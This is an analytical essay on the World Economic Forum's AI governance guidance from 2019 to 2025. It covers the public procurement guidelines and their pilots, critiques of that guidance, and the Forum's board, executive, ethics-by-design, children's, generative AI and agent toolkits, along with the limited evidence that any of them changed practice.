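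The World Economic Forum's workbook describes a tender in which India's patent office required models with 75% accuracy but did not define accuracy or give bidders any historical data to train and test on. The office dropped the requirement after bidders objected.

Under guideline 2, the agency first asks whether it needs AI and what it would do with a flag. If it checked 5,850 claimants at random, it would expect to find about 59 cases of fraud instead of 900, so the tool is useful for deciding whom to investigate. The agency should also compare it with simpler methods, such as matching claims against tax records. But if a flag stopped payments automatically, 4,950 honest people would lose their benefits. One of the workbook's questions is whether eligible people could wrongly lose a benefit.

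Guideline 6 concerns the data behind these figures. Records of past fraud cover only the people whom the agency investigated and caught, so a tool trained on them may reproduce the investigators' habits. The average error rate can also hide large differences between groups. Suppose 20,000 of the honest claimants have irregular earnings and the tool flags 15% of them. That is 3,000 of the wrong flags, while the rate among the other honest claimants is only 2.5%. The agency should ask bidders for error rates by group and disclose what it knows about gaps in its records.

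Under guideline 8, the agency asks who makes the final decision and how a claimant can challenge it. A caseworker who sees only a score cannot tell a correct flag from a mistaken one. The workbook suggests that the RFP require an appeal mechanism, documentation that people with little knowledge of AI can follow, and the simplest system that meets the agency's needs.

Guideline 9 covers what happens once the tool is in use. Fraud changes as people learn what triggers a flag. If the tool eventually caught only 60% of it, it would correctly flag 600 claimants and still wrongly flag 4,950. An agency that investigated only flagged claimants might not notice the decline, because the missed fraud would be among unflagged claimants. It would also have to check a random sample of those. The contract should settle who does this, how often the supplier updates the model, and whether an outside auditor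 may examine it.

All this gives the agency better questions, but no answer to how many wrong flags are acceptable.

### Sanchez-Graells's critique and the 2020 revision

In his 2019 critique, Sanchez-Graells approved of the emphasis on data governance and long-term support, and found the more general advice on planning and teams somewhat useful. But on legislation, accountability and competition (guidelines 4, 8 and 10), he called the document an "issue-spotting instrument". Officials following those guidelines would have to resolve questions on which legal scholars still disagreed, such as how to reconcile a supplier's trade secrets with the public's right to an explanation. He advised other governments to wait and see before adopting the guidelines.

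The 2020 revision did little to settle the trade secrets question. Officials should still find "the right balance", possibly through partial disclosure. Under the 2019 text, buyers were to describe in the RFP how they would preserve due process, which Sanchez-Graells thought naive because the law was unclear. The 2020 guidelines omit this sentence, but their passage on explainability breaks off mid-sentence, so the omission looks more like an editing accident than a reply to him. The workbook's appeal mechanism partly addresses the right to challenge a decision.

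Sanchez-Graells also thought the guidelines assumed more knowledge of data than most public buyers have. Buyers who lacked it would need consultants, who might then have an advantage in the tender. He wanted governments to invest in their own experts first, perhaps in a shared specialist unit. The workbook helps officials know what to ask, but somebody still has to judge the answers. In 2020 the Forum increased the expertise buyers needed by calling for technical, business, legal and ethical experts to score the bids. It allows an agency that cannot check its own data to make the check part of the supplier's job, but the agency then depends on the supplier for an assessment that should have come before the purchase.

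His objection to client references is easier to check. In 2019 the Forum wanted bidders to show examples of ethical practice "complete with client references", which a new company may not have. He recommended deleting this, but the 2020 text keeps it. Elsewhere, the Forum added a warning against burdens that would deter small firms, social enterprises and businesses owned by under-represented groups. The workbook conflicts with that warning, since its strongest advice to look for evidence of earlier uses is for the agencies least able to judge a system themselves. Under the UK version, suppliers are asked for examples of how they have applied their ethics policy, with no mention of client references, so a new company could use an internal project.

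Guideline 4 instructs buyers to review the relevant law and incorporate it in the RFP by reference. Sanchez-Graells replied that the law applies whether or not an RFP mentions it, and that no agency can identify every rule that affects every bidder. The overview table uses the milder phrase "potentially relevant legislation" in both the 2019 and 2020 versions, but the detailed section in 2020 keeps the instruction he criticised.

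### Trials in Britain and Brazil

The UK was the first to try the guidelines, in the Food Standards Agency and the business department. Verdict also lists NHSX, the health service's technology unit at the time, and the World Economic Forum mentions trials in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The workbook's detailed British case study covers the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency, which supervises 23,000 garages that test whether vehicles are roadworthy.

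The agency had too little information to know which garages to inspect. It described this problem in its tender without asking for AI, and learned only from the bids that AI might help. It then worked with a supplier to group garages by factors such as the length, time and results of their tests, and to give each garage a risk score. Staff decide what to do about the scores. The World Economic Forum reports that examiners' preparation time for enforcement visits fell by half and that disciplinary action increased. The agency had not fully planned for maintenance and had to arrange it after the technology was in place.

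*Procurement guidelines for smart sustainable cities*, a guide from the United Nations initiative U4SSC, presents this case as a successful application of most of the Forum's guidelines. But the British government had already described the project in June 2019, three months before the Forum published its guidelines. The case illustrates the advice well, but it is not evidence that agencies do better by following it.

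The two Brazilian pilots of 2021 came after the toolkit. In one, São Paulo's metro wanted cameras and sensors on its trains to find track faults before they caused delays. It used a Brazilian procedure for commissioning technology that still has to be developed, and set up an independent board of specialists to assess the risks. The Forum's Brazilian centre adapted Canada's impact assessment to local law, and the metro published the result with its request for proposals. According to the Forum, this was the first algorithmic impact assessment in Brazil. The pilot showed that an agency could fit the assessment into existing procurement rules, though the Forum's 2022 review includes no results from the maintenance system.

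Hospital das Clínicas, the country's largest hospital complex, focused on the guidelines about data and accountability. It began to connect more than 60 separate computer systems, created new departments and worked on ways to anonymise patient records. The shared data store was unfinished in 2022 but had already helped train a model that supports diagnosis of COVID-19 from lung X-rays. The amount of groundwork supports Sanchez-Graells's point about data, so the review recommends a "phase zero" in which agencies assess their equipment, data and skills before they buy.

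### Tools that governments build themselves

The 2022 review describes the toolkit as successfully implemented around the world, but says that "more evidence is needed to support its market-shaping role", which was the original reason for setting standards through purchasing. Such evidence would be a case where a supplier changed a product for a public contract and then sold the improved version to private customers. Neither Brazilian pilot produced one. The review's proposed measures of success mostly count activities, such as workshops, bids and audits, so an agency could do well on them while still wrongly flagging thousands of people.

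Much government AI also never goes through a tender. *Government by Algorithm* (2020), by David Freeman Engstrom and colleagues, found 157 uses of AI in US federal agencies, of which the agencies had built 84, or about 53%, themselves. The World Economic Forum repeats the 84 and the 53% but mistakenly gives the total as 142, which is the number of agencies surveyed. In Brazil, public bodies had built at least 33 of 44 tools, and five more came from partnerships with universities and research institutes, leaving at most six from commercial suppliers.

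These figures count tools, not spending or people affected, and one purchased system may matter more than ten small internal ones. They still mean that purchasing terms do not cover a large share of the decisions that worried the Forum. The review recommends that governments do the same impact assessments on the tools they build.

### Later use of the guidelines

The Forum also sent the 2019 guidelines, the 2020 revision and the workbook to the US standards body NIST, which had asked for comments in 2021 while preparing a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. NIST received many other comments, so the submission alone is not evidence that the Forum influenced the framework.

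Newer rules and advice have made parts of the 2020 guidelines out of date in the UK. The Office for AI has merged into the science and technology ministry. In February 2025 a new Procurement Act replaced most of the EU-derived rules that the guidelines assumed, and the government published an AI Playbook with its own advice on buying AI. The guidelines also suit a supplier who builds or adapts a system for one agency, but technology has changed, and a department that now subscribes to a general-purpose language model is one customer among many and can rarely inspect the training data.

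In 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent British research body, reviewed the guidance available to local councils and found no clear overall account of how to buy AI in the public interest. The review assessed only the text of the guidance. To find out whether such guidance improves purchases, researchers would have to compare agencies that followed it with similar agencies that did not.

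## Toolkits for company boards and the Forum's later AI guidance, 2020 to 2026

The procurement guidelines came from one of five AI projects that Walz and Firth-Butterfield listed in 2019. The other four were a toolkit for company boards, standards to protect children, material for teaching ethics to technical students, and an effort to rethink how regulators work. The project on regulators is the hardest to trace. In July 2020 the Oxford Faculty of Law (2020) announced a Forum white paper on AI regulation, with frameworks to test in a New Zealand pilot. The white paper covers the same subject, but that does not prove it grew out of the project listed in 2019.

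| Project in 2019 | What followed | Basis for the link |
|---|---|---|
| Unlocking Public Sector AI | Procurement guidelines (2019), toolkit (2020), review of pilots (2022) | Stated |
| AI Board Leadership Toolkit | Board toolkit (January 2020), executive toolkit (January 2022) | Stated |
| Generation AI, on children | Toolkit on AI for children (March 2022) | Same subject |
| Teaching AI Ethics | Collection of material for university teachers, under way in 2019 | Stated |
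| The Regulator of the Future | New Zealand pilot and white paper (2020) | Same subject |

### The board toolkit

A company's directors appoint its executives, oversee its strategy and answer to shareholders. The Forum published its toolkit for directors on 17 January 2020, four days before that year's Davos meeting. According to the World Economic Forum's *Artificial Intelligence Toolkit Helps Companies Protect Society and Their Business* (2020), about 29 countries had AI policies by then, but only a handful of companies had publicly said they had one. More than 100 companies and technology experts worked on the toolkit over a year. Accenture, the Spanish bank BBVA, IBM and the drinks company Suntory supplied fellows, and Saudi Aramco and the law firm Latham & Watkins were among the other contributors.

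The toolkit's guide, the World Economic Forum's *Empowering AI Leadership*, correctly counts 13 modules, while the press release counts 12. The guide describes seven modules on strategy and five on other duties, but its full list also includes one on sustainable development. The Forum probably added that module late and did not correct the other passages.

Every module sets out the board's responsibilities, some tools, a suggested agenda and further reading. The Forum matched the modules to traditional board committees, so an audit committee can read about financial controls, and a risk committee about crisis management, without reading the rest. It strongly recommends the ethics module to every director.

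The responsibilities come from the G20/OECD Principles of Corporate Governance, an international set of guidelines for boards. The World Economic Forum applied each relevant duty in them to AI. For example, directors should act "on a fully informed basis", so they must try to learn how management plans to use AI, what benefits it expects, and what risks and legal changes could affect those plans. Directors will find the toolkit hard to dismiss because it mostly interprets duties they already accept. But under the same principle, directors should act in the best interest of the company and its shareholders. That duty doesn't extend to someone whom the company's software wrongly turns down for a loan, whose protection depends on the ethical standards the board decides to adopt.

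### From a duty to an agenda

The World Economic Forum's *Governance* module begins with a board's duty to ensure that the company has a sound structure for setting objectives and monitoring performance. For AI, the Forum breaks this down into six matters:

- which committee of directors oversees AI
- what an ethics board may do, and how it stays independent
- which risks are specific to AI
- how the company checks compliance and responds to alleged violations
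- how it trains employees and contractors
- what it reports to shareholders

Directors use a four-step worksheet to turn these into assignments. They start with a long list of activities, from choosing an algorithm to retraining employees who lose their jobs, and remove any that do not apply. They then decide whether each activity already has adequate oversight, and whether the company needs an AI ethics board or a new committee. Finally, they give each body one of seven roles: to oversee, approve, decide, recommend, counsel, execute or be informed.

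Suppose an insurer uses software to rank job applicants. Its directors might fill in part of the worksheet like this:

| Activity | AI ethics board | Directors' risk committee | Management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the AI ethics code | Recommends | Approves | Executes |
| Trading accuracy against fairness in the model | Counsels | Oversees | Decides |
| Reviewing decisions that applicants dispute | Is informed | Oversees | Executes |

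The director leading the discussion first speaks to executives and finds out which colleagues are keen and which have doubts. At the first meeting, the directors discuss why the company needs AI governance, whether its existing compliance programmes are adequate, and how to start on ethical principles. Later they can ask whether actual decisions and managers' incentives match the framework. These later questions may be the most useful for the insurer. If its managers earn a bonus for filling posts quickly, they have a reason to neglect disputed rejections, regardless of the worksheet's instructions.

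The ethics module adds five tools for drafting a code, setting up an ethics board, choosing its members, assessing the draft code and checking that the company follows it. The Forum had reviewed existing codes and found that they used the same words for different things, and that technology companies' codes were often more aspirational than helpful. It therefore told companies to write their own. It also wanted employees and outsiders who report unethical conduct to have confidential access to an independent director.

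Management may ignore the advice of an ethics board whose role is to "counsel", but a board that must "approve" a project can stop it. The difference mattered at the police equipment maker Axon, whose ethics board the Forum had used as an example. In 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against a police trial of drones armed with Tasers. After a school shooting in Texas, Axon's chief executive announced plans to develop such drones for schools anyway. Nine board members resigned, and the company paused the project. The worksheet would have made the board's weak position clear in advance, but the Forum lets each company choose its board's role.

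SwissCognitive's *The World Economic Forum Jumps on the Artificial Intelligence Bandwagon* (2020), a repost of a Forbes column, called the toolkit "high level", as one would expect for directors with "broad but shallow oversight". The column was based only on the overview and the ethics section. The governance worksheet is much more detailed, but it covers topics rather than limits. Directors learn that somebody should define unacceptable performance, but not what level of error a hiring or medical system might reasonably have.

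### Ethics by Design

The board toolkit is mainly about who decides. The World Economic Forum's *Ethics by Design* (2020), which followed in December, is about why people with good intentions and a code of ethics still decide badly. The Forum wrote it with the consultancy Deloitte and the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics at Santa Clara University. They argue that behaviour depends more on a person's situation than most of us think, so a company should redesign the situation as well as train the person. From an essay by the behavioural scientists Nicholas Epley and David Tannenbaum they take three things to design for:

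- *Attention.* People overlook an ethical problem when they are busy with something else. A reminder or checklist at the right moment can help. One company put its human rights assessment into the approval process for sales, because that was when the issue mattered.
- *Construal*, meaning how people interpret a situation. In one experiment, students cooperated less in a game when the researchers called it the "Wall Street Game" than when they called it the "Community Game".
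- *Motivation.* Money can crowd out the wish to do right, and social norms are often cheaper and more effective. The British tax agency found that payment rose by 6.8% when it told late payers that they were among the few in their town, against 3.9% when its letter left out the town.

These experiments are stronger evidence than most white papers on AI ethics offer, but none of them took place in a company developing AI. Published results of this kind also tend to exaggerate the effect. Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos (2022) compared nudges in academic journals with 126 trials by two American "nudge units", which covered 23 million people. The average effect was 8.7 percentage points in the journals and 1.4 in the units' trials. A company that adds a reminder to its software should probably expect an effect closer to 1.4 points.

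The team interviewed executives at 13 companies, seven of them in the Fortune 500, across seven countries. It reported that ethical reviews during product development were becoming standard, and that construal was the hardest part. Even employees who recognised an issue as ethical struggled to reach a decision that reflected the company's principles. The paper's ten recommendations include a written rubric for such decisions, regular self-assessment, and attention to ethics in hiring and evaluation.

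The team considered its hypothesis, that the three elements work best together, "confirmed", but thirteen interviews cannot confirm it. The executives were describing their own companies, the team did not compare them with companies that lacked such programmes, and it explained failures such as Boeing's 737 MAX after the event. One of the successes is the software company DataRobot, which tracked how often the media mentioned it in connection with ethics, a measure of publicity rather than conduct. Five of the seven lead contributors also came from companies with an interest in the findings: four from Deloitte, which sells advice on ethical technology, and one on secondment from Salesforce, whose ethics office receives an approving profile.

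*Ethics by Design* presented Microsoft's Ethics and Society group as an example of all three elements. In March 2023 the technology newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft had laid off the whole team, which had about 30 members in 2020. The company kept its central Office of Responsible AI, but the conditions that the paper wanted companies to create had depended on management continuing to fund the team.

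### The "implementation gap"

*Ethics by Design* cites a count of at least 160 sets of AI principles. In January 2021 the Forum put the number at more than 175 and described an "implementation gap" between defining ethical standards and applying them. AIwire's *World Economic Forum Tackling Ethical AI* (2021) attributes the 175 sets to the Forum's own group, but the figure makes sense only as a count of those issued by organisations worldwide.

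The Forum set up the Global AI Action Alliance to close the gap, with working groups and more than 100 partner organisations. Its steering committee included IBM chief executive Arvind Krishna and International Trade Union Confederation general secretary Sharan Burrow, as well as the OECD and UNESCO. ETCentric's *World Economic Forum Introduces Global AI Action Alliance* reports that the alliance received $500,000 from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation.

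A toolkit can help companies that want to follow the principles but lack the means. Calling the problem a gap in implementation suggests that companies in general are in this position. But a better checklist will not motivate a company that has none of the motives listed in the 2019 white paper, such as legal compulsion or expected gain.

### Guidance for executives, parents and buyers

In January 2022 the Forum extended its board guidance to the "C-suite", meaning chief executives and the officers directly below them. Saudi Aramco's chief digital officer had proposed such an extension when the board toolkit came out. The new guidance builds on that earlier toolkit, according to the World Economic Forum's *C-Suite Toolkit Helps Executives Navigate the Artificial Intelligence Landscape* (2022). The Forum's *Empowering AI Leadership* (2022) says the guidance was meant to help executives understand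 how AI affects their roles, ask the right questions and identify the main trade-offs. By then the EU was debating its AI Act, and Theos Evgeniou, a professor at the business school INSEAD, said companies needed new ways to manage AI risks, partly to comply with upcoming regulations.

The children's toolkit followed in March, with separate guidance for executives, product teams, parents and children. The *C-suite and corporate decision-makers’ checklist* starts with legal duties. It then advises executives to accept internal and, if possible, external oversight, to report on compliance in language that buyers can understand, and to include ethicists and privacy specialists in their teams. The toolkit also proposes a label for AI products, with a code that parents can scan to find out, for instance, what sensors a toy has and how it uses data.

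A label like this might have warned parents about Cayla, the doll that Germany banned in 2017, if the manufacturer had filled it in honestly and the parents had read it. The toolkit can supplement the privacy legislation that Walz and Firth-Butterfield favoured, but in a country without such a law, the child's protection depends on the seller and the parent.

Work on two other topics from the early papers, procurement and certification, also continued. In 2023 the Forum published procurement guidelines for private companies, which face many of the same problems as public buyers but have more freedom to choose a supplier and fewer duties to explain the choice. A working group on certification, one of the eight instruments in the 2019 white paper, reported in 2024.

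### Generative AI and agents

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 shifted the Forum's focus to generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. In 2023 the Forum formed the AI Governance Alliance, with IBM and Accenture as "knowledge partners", according to the Technical University of Munich's *Prof. Gasser is part of the World Economic Forum's AI Governance Alliance*. The alliance published three papers on generative AI in January 2024. IT-Online lists their subjects as governance, gaining value from the technology, and responsible development and deployment. The paper on development and deployment divides safeguards among those who build a model, those who adapt it and those who use it.

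*Global AI Governance Alliance calls for inclusive access to AI data* (Burger, 2024) reports that the alliance also called for better data across nations, wider access to computing power, and foundation models (large general-purpose models on which others build products) adapted to local needs. The 2018 paper on discrimination had raised concerns about people in poor countries who leave few records. By 2024 there was also concern that those countries might not be able to build or adapt AI systems at all.

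A longer paper for policymakers came out in October 2024. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Governance in the Age of Generative AI* (2024), its contributors included Urs Gasser, whose work on AI governance the board toolkit had already recommended. The paper advises governments to use existing law first and fill the gaps, involve the whole of society, and prepare for further change. This approach is close to agile governance, and the advice on existing law also fits the Cayla case.

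In November 2025 the Forum published *AI Agents in Action*, written with the consultancy Capgemini, about AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence. It proposes classifying these agents by features such as their autonomy, predictability and surroundings, and basing the strictness of safeguards on that classification. The procurement guidelines had also matched effort to risk, and the board toolkit had called for directors to decide whether humans should be in the decision-making loop, out of it, or over it with the power to intervene.

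The early papers do not account for how far companies would come to depend on a few suppliers' models. The board toolkit assumes that somebody in the company, or a contractor, sets a system's objective and chooses its algorithm. A company that subscribes to a general-purpose model does neither, yet the worksheet holds it responsible for the training data. The toolkit also described systems that think and act like people as "many years away". It dealt better with staff running AI on their own, since the worksheet includes rules for individuals who want to operate their own AI systems. This was a minor item in 2020, but it became urgent once any employee could paste a confidential file into a chatbot.

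### Writing the rules with the companies

Companies that would have to apply the Forum's guidance helped write much of it. IBM alone supplied a fellow for the board toolkit, a member of the 2021 alliance's steering committee and a knowledge partner for the alliance's successor. The main criticism is that voluntary guidance can take the place of regulation, because governments may see less need to legislate when companies adopt codes and set up committees. In 2019 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the EU's expert group on AI, accused industry of cultivating ethical debates to delay or prevent effective law, and called this "ethics washing". According to the Council of Europe, the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency held that ethical standards should accompany a rights-based approach rather than replace it.

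Defenders of the Forum can reply that guidance fails if nobody consults the people who must apply it. A bank director knows things a regulator may not, such as which committee has time to read an audit. Defenders can also point out that the Forum called for binding law in 2019, so its toolkits were never meant to be sufficient.

This is a good reply for procedures, but it is weaker for limits on what a company may sell, where the company's interest and the public's can conflict. *Ethics by Design* unintentionally supports the critics on this point. It reports that Amazon stopped police use of its facial recognition software after a public outcry, and that Google clarified only after another outcry that Duplex, its telephone assistant, would identify itself as a machine. One counterexample comes from a Microsoft executive, who said the company interviewed voice actors about its synthetic voices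 and then restricted the product, though this is the company's own account.

None of this shows that the Forum's guidance delayed any law, and it would be equally hard to show that the guidance helped. The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, after most of these documents had appeared.

### Evidence on company practice

No published study appears to have tested any of the Forum's company toolkits. The responsibility module mentions directors who piloted the board toolkit, but not how many there were or what their companies did differently afterwards.

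The nearest experiment tested a code of ethics for programmers. Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill (2018) gave 11 short ethical dilemmas to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. They told some participants to consider the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional body in computing, and found no observable difference between their answers and those of a control group. This fits the Forum's view that a code alone changes little, though reading a code before a survey is a much weaker intervention than reorganising a company.

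Bogdana Rakova and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 people working on responsible AI in 19 organisations, and the answers suggest where reorganisation is difficult. Many described unclear accountability and incentives that did not reward the work. The board toolkit includes the right questions on both subjects, but it is not known whether directors who ask them then change the incentives.

Legal duties do not guarantee compliance either. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an annual bias audit and publish a summary. Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers, who found audit reports from only 18. The others were not necessarily breaking the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether their tools fall under it.
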